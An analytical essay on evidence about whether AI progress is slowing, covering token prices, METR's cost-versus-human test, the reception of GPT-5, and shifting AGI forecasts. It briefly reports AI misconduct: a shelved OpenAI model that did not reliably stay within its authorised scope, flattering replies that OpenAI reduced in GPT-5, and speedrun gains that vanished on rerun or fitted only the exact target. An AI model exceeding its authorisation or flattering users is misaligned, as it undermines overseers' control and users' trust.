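If a new ability at first takes 30 times as much thinking, and prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, its cost returns to the old level in about 18 to 25 months. Ord's cost claim would then mean only a delay before each new ability becomes affordable. The delay would be longer if prices fell more slowly, as they may have done in 2026.

### Prices in 2026

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that the quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The index combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores. Other reasonable ways of building the index gave central estimates between 29% and 59%.

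The whole fall happened in 2025, mostly when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the market. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, although its uncertainty interval allows for a moderate fall or rise. Higher GPU rental prices could explain part of this pause.

A fall of 40% a year is much slower than a 5- to 10-fold fall, mainly because Zhu's index covers all models on sale, while Gundlach and colleagues follow the best-value ones. The level of capability probably matters too. Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above the median capability of January 2025, and its price per token fell about 1.6-fold a year, close to the 1.7-fold that Gundlach and colleagues found for their lowest-scoring group. Only 14 models in the data exceeded that median in January 2025, but 268 did by July 2026, so it had become an ordinary level.

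A price per token also misses changes in how many tokens a model uses. Zhu therefore tried to measure the price per completed task, but the sign of the result depends on the window:

| Period and method | Yearly change in price per task | 95% interval, in logs |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to July 2026, one regression for all months | +36% | −0.61 to +1.45 |
| September 2025 to July 2026, 7-month windows | +120% | −0.16 to +1.75 |
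| March to July 2026, 13-month windows | −38% | −1.45 to +0.62 |

All three intervals include zero. The main problem is the token counts, which the data supplier measured only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month. In the November revision, Zhu withdrew a conclusion about price per task that the paper's first version had drawn in August.

According to Zhu, Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. They use the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget at each date. Zhu's data can't be used to test this estimate because they cover only 14 of the 87 models that set those lowest costs. The evidence for rapid price falls is therefore good up to late 2025 but much weaker for 2026.

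### When an agent costs more than a person

All these figures compare AI models with one another. In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure that compares the cost of AI models with that of human labour. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same amount on a problem. The agent is better value only below that budget.

METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR concluded from interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI model that making training 1% faster takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

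Six AI models then tried to improve on the record from March 2026, with budgets of up to $10,000 each for tokens and computing time. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had expenditure horizons of $0, because their apparent gains disappeared when METR reran their solutions. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's, because some of the changes worked only for that exact target.

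As spending rose, the newer models' gains grew roughly logarithmically, while people's gains grew roughly in proportion. If those trends continue, people eventually become better value, which is Ord's worry about longer thinking in practical form. But GPU experiments made up 70 to 90% of most runs' costs, so the result is due more to inefficient experimenting than to expensive thinking.

The horizons also depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

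| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Even $3,300 is small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human labour that METR estimates has gone into the contest. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, achieved nothing, while GPT-5.5, released eight months later, reached $2,300. That is an improvement on a measure that counts cost, but the result comes from one problem, and METR can't rule out that developers had trained their models on that problem.

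The test did not include Opus 5 or other models released around the time of the study. It also did not include people working with AI, although most researchers use AI that way. METR expects that returns to spending on agents will one day stop shrinking faster than returns to spending on people. The two curves would then no longer cross, and expenditure horizons would be undefined.

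## What disappointing flagship releases show

Three flagship releases fell short of expectations in 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in February, Meta's Llama 4 in April and OpenAI's GPT-5 in August. Critics took them as signs that AI progress was flattening. GPT-4.5 does suggest that making a model bigger had become a poor way to spend money. But GPT-5 seemed a smaller advance than it was because people compared it with models only a few months old.

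### GPT-4.5 and Llama 4

GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it launched and, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), probably an attempt to build GPT-5. Quartz reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "giant" and "expensive" at the launch and warned that it wouldn't crush benchmarks. The scores in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) were consistent with his warning.

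| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, science | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| MMMLU, multilingual knowledge | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all four tests but lost to o3-mini, a small model with reasoning training, on three of them. It also cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o per input token and 15 times as much per output token, according to the prices in Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (2025). Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, liked the model and found everything "a little bit better", though not in ways that were easy to point to, according to Dow Jones' *OpenAI unveils new ChatGPT 4.5 model* (2025). In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5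 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow tested whether GPT-4.5 scored as well as its compute would predict. The test used eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta had released within eight months. Methods had little time to improve over that period, so the differences in the models' scores mostly show the effect of compute. GPT-4.5 scored at least as well as this trend predicts for a model with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, so by this test, returns to pretraining had not collapsed. But GPT-4.5 came two years after GPT-4 and should also have gained from better methods, which makes matching the compute trend a modest result.

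Llama 4's predecessor, Llama 3.1, was the first open-weight model (one that anyone can download) to compete with GPT-4. According to Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on a Saturday and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, which was still in training. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Meta's head of generative AI said that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics benchmarks. But the newsletter article *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reported that Behemoth trailed o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

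Meta had also advertised a high score for Maverick on LMArena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, but it released a different version from the one that earned the score. LMArena responded that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to appeal to voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Interconnects called the released model "quite smart" and attributed much of the damage to the launch.

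This makes Llama 4 poor evidence about the limits of compute, particularly since Interconnects notes that its design needed less training compute than Llama 3's. Behemoth is more relevant because Epoch AI estimates that it used more than three times GPT-4's training compute, yet it did not clearly outperform the best rival models. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's success that spring suggests that the problem was Meta's methods rather than a limit on the whole field.

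### The reception of GPT-5

Many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Altman raised expectations further by posting a picture of the Death Star from *Star Wars* before the launch, then comparing GPT-5 to a "legitimate PhD level expert" in any subject.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Its *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reported that the model scored 94.6% on AIME 2025 and 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified. It also claimed that GPT-5's answers when reasoning were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error, and that the model outperformed o3 while writing 50 to 80% fewer tokens.

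Many users were unimpressed by GPT-5. Marcus called the model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming" in *GPT-5* and said it was barely better than Grok 4, released a month earlier. On Polymarket, a prediction market, the chance that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour. Newport reported in a New Yorker essay that more than 4,000 people had signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o, and he asked whether AI was about as good as it would be for a while. Wilkins went further in Futurism's *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We’ve Already Hit Peak AI*, writing that the technology "really isn't getting better".

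Some of these complaints were about the launch. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, another newsletter article, lists misleading graphs, usage limits, a faulty system for switching between models and the sudden removal of older models. Others may have been about GPT-5's manner. OpenAI had reduced the share of flattering replies from 14.5% to under 6% on tests designed to provoke them, and acknowledged that reducing flattery can make users less satisfied.

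In *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (Krietzberg, 2025), an AI researcher said that GPT-5 was better, but a disappointment "relative to what people were expecting". Even Marcus conceded that it might be a "moderate quantitative improvement".

### Why GPT-5 felt small

OpenAI's earlier reasoning models had already delivered most of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5. On METR's original tasks, the 50% time horizon was 5 minutes for GPT-4, 94 minutes for o3 and 137 minutes for GPT-5. That is 4.8 doublings from GPT-4 to GPT-5, of which o3 had achieved 4.2. The journalist Garrison Lovely argues in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* that OpenAI could have given the name GPT-5 to o3, announced in December 2024, and that the name would have seemed better deserved.

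Even the last step, from o3 to GPT-5, was not unusually small. A rise from 94 to 137 minutes in under four months is a doubling time of about seven months, which matches the long-run trend. METR's enlarged suite shows a larger step, from 2 hours to about 3 hours 30 minutes, or a doubling time of four to five months. Both estimates are uncertain because each compares only two models.

GPT-5 also changed the product by combining a fast model and a slower reasoning model with a router that sent each question to one of them. The fast model replaced GPT-4o and the reasoning model replaced o3, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a system of models*. A subscriber who had relied on o3 therefore saw a modest upgrade. A free user with a hard question might have seen a large upgrade if the router sent it to the reasoning model, but little change if it went to the fast model.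 Users also had little reason to notice that the reasoning model needed fewer tokens, which made it cheaper for OpenAI to run.

Each earlier GPT generation used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the last, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5. It attributes the drop to reasoning training, which it says let developers cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and the same amount of post-training.

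Combining the new method with a model as large as GPT-4.5 might have produced an even better model. Epoch AI believes OpenAI lacked the time, experimental compute and training data to combine them while Anthropic was beating it at coding. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

If this account is right, GPT-5 did not test what another hundredfold increase in compute would achieve. A sceptic can reply that OpenAI chose a smaller model because GPT-4.5 had shown larger ones to be poor value. That is a fair point about pretraining, and it fits the bear case's claim that pretraining had become expensive. OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development was rising too, with projections cited by Epoch AI showing growth from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. But GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks with a smaller final training run, so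 pretraining could become poor value without progress slowing.

### GPT-5 compared with GPT-4

Lovely argues that critics compared GPT-5 with rivals from the previous few months but remembered GPT-4 as a leap over much older models. In his direct comparison, GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 on a composite of benchmarks and GPT-5 scored 69, while the price per million tokens fell from $37.50 to $3.44. The time horizons he cites also allow a comparison with the previous generation.

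| | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time between releases | 34 months | 29 months |
| 50% time horizon | 9 seconds to 5 minutes | 5 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Growth | 33-fold | 27-fold |
| Average doubling time | 6.7 months | 6.1 months |

Lovely interprets the smaller multiple as a possible "relative slowdown", but the second period was shorter, and the horizon grew slightly faster during it.

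A *New Scientist* journalist said that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was smaller on some benchmarks than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. One was HumanEval, a coding test on which GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%. The second gain is smaller in percentage points, but only 33 points were left to gain after GPT-4. The failure rate fell threefold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and fivefold from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

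Lovely concedes that some improvements matter more than their size suggests. The original GPT-3 could barely follow instructions, and chatbots became useful to the public once later models could. GPT-5 did not change what ordinary users could do as obviously. His comparison also averages over 29 months, so it might not show a slowdown in the last few. Ruling that out requires results from models released after GPT-5.

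### Smaller steps from more frequent releases

Developers now release models far more often than when GPT-4 appeared. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had released 44 major models in 2026 by 18 November, or about one a week, including 12 in the last six weeks, according to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026). When releases are more frequent, each model improves less on the one before, even if yearly progress stays the same.

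| Time between models | Growth in time horizon if it doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 64-fold | 11-fold |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 4 months | 2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |

Someone who tries a new model every month at the faster pace sees a gain of about 19% each time, and will probably be less impressed than someone who waits a year at the slower pace and sees a gain of more than 200%. Hardly anyone could tell a monthly gain of 19% from one of 10%, so users' impressions of successive models are a poor way to detect a slowdown.

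At least one disappointing flagship release is likely whether AI progress is steady or flattening. Suppose one release in five disappoints when progress is steady and one in two when it is flattening. Over ten releases, the chance of at least one disappointment is 89% with steady progress and 99.9% with flattening, so a single disappointment is weak evidence of flattening. Three in a row would be much stronger evidence, because they would be about 16 times as likely if progress were flattening.

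OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which topped leaderboards, between two of the three disappointing releases of 2025, Llama 4 and GPT-5. If the whole field had been slowing, rivals' next models should have disappointed too, and the field's best model should have improved on the previous year's best by less than in earlier years.

### Releases after GPT-5

Several models overtook GPT-5 within four months. According to *Six months of LLM progress*, Random Chaos' summary of a talk by Willison, the lead changed five times, and GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each held it for a while. Willison thought it mattered more that coding agents had gone from often working to reliably working because of a year of reinforcement learning.

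Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, calls this the "November 2025 inflection point". He means that agents became good enough for daily use, whereas the inflection point of an S-curve is where growth starts to slow. This is one programmer's judgement, but it counts against Newport's suggestion of a lasting plateau, at least for programming. The change came in models with minor version numbers, such as 4.5 and 5.1, after the long-awaited GPT-5 had felt like a small step.

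Marcus remained sceptical in 2026. He played down Claude Mythos Preview in the spring and disputed in September that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026). Both positions could be true even if progress has not slowed. In his essay on GPT-5, Marcus defined hitting a wall as making real progress on some dimensions but none on others, such as handling situations unlike those in the training data. Better benchmark scores can't easily refute that claim, but they also don't support the idea that AI progress is slowing.

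TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight more releases from four companies in ten days that month. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on the FrontierSWE v2 benchmark, compared with 62.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September. Fable 5.2 then scored 65 on the independent Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, taking first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

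When models come out in quick succession, each gain can look small even if progress is fast. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra and reported a gain of 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with many steps. The same gain every eleven weeks would add up to about 25 points in a year. OpenAI also cut the price per token by 20%.

These scores come from the companies themselves. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beats Fable 5.2 on the same test at 5% of the cost, although the two models cost the same per token. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026) notes that the difference may come from the number of tokens used or from test conditions that OpenAI chose.

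### Shelved models

A company may also withhold a flagship model. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it because internal tests found that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This failure of control is not evidence that the model was weak. A more capable agent can be harder to release, because it can do more damage when it exceeds its instructions. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, so customers waited only a few weeks longer for a better model.

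Google's reason for shelving Gemini 3.5 Pro is less clear. United Daily News mentioned the decision in *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model* (2026), and Amar Ujala's list of Google's releases for the year includes Gemini 3.1 Pro and several smaller Flash models but not 3.5 Pro. Google may have found the model too weak or expected Gemini 4 to make it obsolete. If it was too weak, the setback did not last, because Gemini 4 Carbon led the Artificial Analysis index in November before Fable 5.2 overtook it.

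Shelved models therefore support the argument that AI progress is flattening only if companies held them back for weak performance and no better model follows. Neither example meets both conditions.

### Business returns and revenue

AI can disappoint businesses even while the models improve. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as a year earlier. But among companies with revenue above $1 billion, the share expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40%.

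Developers' revenue suggests the opposite. In late November 2026, Michael Parekh's *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* put Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's had been above $65 billion at the end of July. OpenAI's had been just over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News in *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026), so it had grown about 3.5-fold.

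Neither figure measures capability directly. Revenue could grow for years after models stopped improving, as more companies adopted AI and existing customers found new uses for it. It might also stay flat if models became twice as useful while competition halved their prices. Revenue also depends on sales staff, contracts and whether a developer has enough chips to serve its customers.

McKinsey measures the share of companies that report any effect, so its figure does not change when a company's gain grows from 1% of profit to 5%. Companies may also need to reorganise their work before AI raises profits, and competition can force them to pass the savings on to customers. A flat share is good evidence that wider use has not yet brought widespread financial gains, but it is consistent with fast, steady or slowing progress in the models.

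Revenue is better evidence of whether developers can afford to keep scaling. OpenAI's revenue run rate of about $70 billion exceeds the roughly $50 billion it has committed to spend on compute in 2026, although its revenue for the full year will be lower than that rate. The company also has to cover staff and other costs. If its compute bill tripled again in 2027, it would reach $150 billion, more than twice the current run rate.

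## What changing forecasts of AGI show

In the second half of 2025, many forecasters moved their AGI dates later, which supporters of the bear case count as a third sign that progress is flattening. But many of the same forecasters had moved their dates earlier a few months before, and they moved them earlier again in 2026. Most of the later dates came from corrections to forecasters' models, the passing of time, or the absence of jumps in capability that forecasters had thought likely. Few came from a measured slowdown.

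### Two reversals in about a year

In January 2026, the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours published an account of how AGI forecasts had swung. A year earlier, OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, had made short timelines popular. Sam Altman said OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably 3 to 5 years away, and Dario Amodei expected a "country of geniuses" in a data centre within 2 to 3 years. *AI 2027* was widely read that spring and added to the excitement.

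Several disappointments followed. People had hoped that reasoning training on mathematics and code would also improve models at messier tasks, but the new models still could not book a flight on their own. A senior employee at an AI company told the podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, that this had lengthened his own timeline to AGI, because he had seen such transfer as one route to very rapid progress. Analysts also came to believe, largely because of Ord's work, that most of the recent gains came from letting models think for longer, which developers could not keep extending at the same rate. Models also still did not learn on the job as a new employee does.

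Wiblin was not confident that this reasoning was right, because developers had repeatedly scaled up one method until its returns shrank, then found another. He also noted that GPT-5 was on the faster trend that the Epoch Capabilities Index had followed since 2024. Forecasters were moving their AGI dates later while the broadest measure of capability showed no slowdown.

In a February update, 80,000 Hours reported that within weeks experts were shortening their timelines again, after Anthropic and OpenAI released much better coding models on the same day. It warned that both swings, toward longer timelines and then back toward shorter ones, had probably gone too far. Models might just have become useful enough for workplaces to adopt, while the underlying pace of progress stayed the same.

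Wiblin wrote in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that by July he had brought his own forecast forward by about a year. In January, he thought fully automated AI research was plausible by 2029 or 2030 and would have been shocked to see it in 2027. He now found it plausible in 2028 and could imagine it in 2027. Useful agents had arrived about a year earlier than he expected, and developers' revenue had grown much faster. He also withdrew part of his January argument about the cost of thinking, because Redwood Research had found that AI's cost on METR's tasks stayed at around 3% of the human cost.

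METR's time horizons had kept doubling every four months, as he expected, so they did not change his forecast. AI's poor performance at messy work, such as running a shop, was his one reason for a later date.

### What a moved date can prove

A median date can move later without any bad news. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each year, provided it has not arrived already. The chance that it still has not arrived after n years is 0.9^n, and the median is the n at which this equals one half:

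n = ln(0.5) / ln(0.9) ≈ 6.6 years

If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the median arrival date at the start of 2025 is August 2031. If AGI doesn't arrive in 2025 and the yearly chance stays at 10%, the median at the start of 2026 is August 2032. The median date moves a year later for every year without AGI, even if progress never slows.

A simple correction is to track the time remaining from the date of the forecast to the median date. In this example it stays at 6.6 years. The table does this for a question on Metaculus, a forecasting website, about when the first general AI system will arrive. The first two dates come from 80,000 Hours, the third from Metaculus's list of AGI questions, and the last from a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog.

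| Date of forecast | Median date for AGI | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | 6.5 years |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | 7.8 years |
| July 2026 | October 2032 | 6.2 years |
| September 2026 | February 2033 | 6.4 years |

During 2025 the forecast date of AGI moved 28 months later, but the remaining time grew by only 16 months because a year had passed. Assuming a constant yearly chance of AGI, that chance fell from about 10% to 8.5%. By September 2026 the forecast date was still 19 months later than at the start of 2025, but the remaining time was back to what it had been then.

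Even the 16 months may overstate how much pessimism grew. 80,000 Hours thinks the years 2028 to 2032 could be decisive, because by 2032 AI will use so much of the world's supply of chips, electricity and technical staff that developers won't be able to expand as fast. A forecaster who agrees might put the yearly chance of AGI at 10% until the end of 2031 and 4% afterwards. At the start of 2025, the median is again August 2031. If AGI hasn't arrived a year later, only six of the 10% years remain, and they give a combined 47% chance of AGI. The median therefore moves 23 months later, to mid-2033, even though the forecaster's yearly estimates haven't changed.

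Someone who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 13 years would push their median back by only six months after an uneventful year. Depending on the shape of the forecast, the passage of time alone could therefore account for between 6 and 23 of the 28 months.

Metaculus also has a question on "weakly general AI", which has easier criteria. Its median date moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, to August 2028. If it moved by less than the eleven months that passed, the forecast wait still became shorter.

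### Greenblatt's revision of August 2025

Ryan Greenblatt explained his revision in unusual detail in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). At the start of 2025, he saw a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029, and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. In August he lowered these to about 15% and 45%.

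He did not think progress had slowed. By his estimates, METR's time horizon had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. But he had previously thought that much faster progress was plausible, perhaps enough to reach an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, almost two doublings short of that. He also suspected that the faster pace of 2025 came from a single jump at o3, and that progress since then had been closer to the historical average.

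He now expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years. At that rate, AI would need about four years to reach 80% reliability on tasks that take a person a month. He thought automating research engineering would probably take more than a year after that, and automating the rest of AI research another 3 to 18 months. AI could speed up some of these steps by helping with its own development. Even so, full automation before 2028 would require a large breakthrough, and he roughly halved his estimate of the chance of reaching it within three years.

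The passage of time explains little of Greenblatt's first change and about half of the second. If each starting probability came from a constant yearly chance, seven and a half uneventful months would have lowered the 25% to about 22% and the 50% to about 47%. The rest reflects a change of view, mainly about the chance of a sudden acceleration. He counted the year's data as evidence against AI having reached the top of an S-curve shortly after GPT-4. His post therefore gives the bear case very little support, although he worried about weaker returns to pretraining and possible diminishing returns to reinforcement learning. In a Redwood Research comment, he added that GPT-5 had mainly prompted him to write and that most of the update came from the year as a whole.

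Greenblatt's expected pace soon looked too slow. A doubling time of 170 days, counted from GPT-5's time horizon on METR's enlarged task suite, gives a horizon of about 7 hours for February 2026. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though the wide interval around that estimate included 7. In the 2026 Redwood Research post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. The new figure was slightly above his estimate at the start of 2025, even though less time remained.

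### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's successive dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project, where Eli Lifland is a forecaster. Both have good forecasting records. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Lifland ranked first in a forecasting programme run by RAND, a research organisation, and an early essay in which Kokotajlo predicted the years to 2026 reads like a slightly garbled but reasonable history of that period.

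*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI taking over coding and then AI research during 2027. 80,000 Hours reports that the writers expected a superhuman coder to arrive about a year and a half later than in the story, which would be around late 2028.

Since then the group has used two main milestones. The Automated Coder is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The Superhuman AI Researcher is more demanding and covers the rest of AI research. The dates for the Automated Coder come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and, for Lifland, AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

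| Forecast published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| 2 April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 16 August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The press treated the December forecast as a long delay, but it was comparing a median forecast with a scenario that the writers had always considered fast. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the process would take about three years longer and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* summarises a post in which the group corrected such reports and said it had never been confident of AGI in 2027. Kokotajlo's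 new date for automated coding was roughly a year later than the writers' original expectation of late 2028, but nine months had passed, so the remaining time had barely changed.

A correction to the model could explain all of that move. The group's first model did not account for AI research getting harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. According to 80,000 Hours, including this effect pushed the dates back by one to two years. Kokotajlo also said that events were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put measured progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised this to about 75%. Since the scenario described extremely fast progress, falling behind it does not imply a slowdown.

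In April, Kokotajlo moved his forecast for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier, which cut the remaining wait from about four years to a little over two. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's forecasts only slightly in August, although it changed their method. They had relied on METR's time horizons, but nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

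The November change was much larger. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's report on Anthropic implied a speed-up of that size. They tried several ways of forecasting the Superhuman AI Researcher from there:

| Method | Forecast |
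|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in AI's judgement about which research ideas to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI raises their productivity | Mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between the first three forecasts is less impressive than it looks, because the methods depend heavily on Anthropic's figures or METR's study of Anthropic. The fourth forecast moved later when the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May. Lifland and colleagues could not establish why their earlier model had failed.

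This update is also hard to reconcile with the one in July. The group had found that measured capabilities were advancing at 75% of the scenario's pace, but in November it estimated that AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI is helping researchers more than its benchmark scores suggest, or one of the estimates is wrong. Naam, whose data from OpenAI and Google show much weaker performance on real research tasks, thinks the forecasts of imminent superintelligence are badly misleading.

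In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

### Four causes of a later date

Apart from the passage of time, a forecaster may move the predicted date of AGI later because measured progress has slowed, because progress has stayed on trend when the forecaster expected a jump, or because the definition of AGI or the forecasting model has changed. Only slower measured progress is direct evidence that AI progress has begun to flatten.

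Forecasts of AGI can differ by decades because they define it differently. Suppose a survey uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which it must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. An expert gives AGI in this sense an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it does.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, but the expert gives a 20% chance that it won't. With that chance included, the expert's probability of AGI reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which happens after 2050. Replacing Metaculus's date of about 2033 with this expert's 2050 would look like a 17-year delay, but the two dates are forecasts for different questions.

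The main cases of 2025 and early 2026 can be classified as follows.

| Revision | Main causes |
|---|---|
| Metaculus, during 2025 | The calendar, and probably the missing jump from reasoning training |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | Progress near its trend where he had thought a jump plausible |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | A changed model, and progress slower than a very fast scenario |
| Wiblin's account, January 2026 | A changed view of what had produced recent gains, which he partly withdrew in July |
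| Press reports of a delay to *AI 2027* | A comparison of a scenario with a median forecast |

None of these changes came mainly from slower measured progress. The Metaculus entry is the least certain, because its median combines forecasts that hundreds of people made for different reasons.

The absence of a jump can still support part of the bear case. If reasoning training had made models good at every kind of office work, that would have been strong evidence against Ruthenis's view that such gains stay narrow. It did not do so in 2025, which made his view more plausible. But this evidence is about whether present methods will reach AGI, and capability could keep rising quickly in coding and mathematics whether or not they do.

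### Leaders who keep AGI a few years away

Company leaders' forecasts are better evidence for the bear case. In August 2023 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that something close to AGI could be two or three years away. In early 2025 he was still saying two to three years. If his estimate didn't shrink in a year and a half, either progress had slowed or he never knew how far away AGI was. Leaders also have a reason to say AGI is close, since they are asking investors for enormous sums.

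In the 10% example, the predicted arrival of AGI stays the same number of years away even though progress is steady, so a constant distance doesn't by itself show that progress has slowed. But "two to three years" implies a much higher yearly chance than 10%, and repeated failures should reduce trust in whoever makes such predictions. If a leader gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving within three years, and such forecasts are well calibrated, they will still fail one time in five. Two failures in a row, over separate periods, would happen only about 4% of the time.

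In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at least equal to those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research notes that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that this was still roughly the company's view. By then the forecast date was about a year and a half away, down from nearly two years. If no such system appears by the spring of 2027, Anthropic will have been too optimistic. That would count against its judgement, but AI could still be progressing fast towards a target further away than the company thought.

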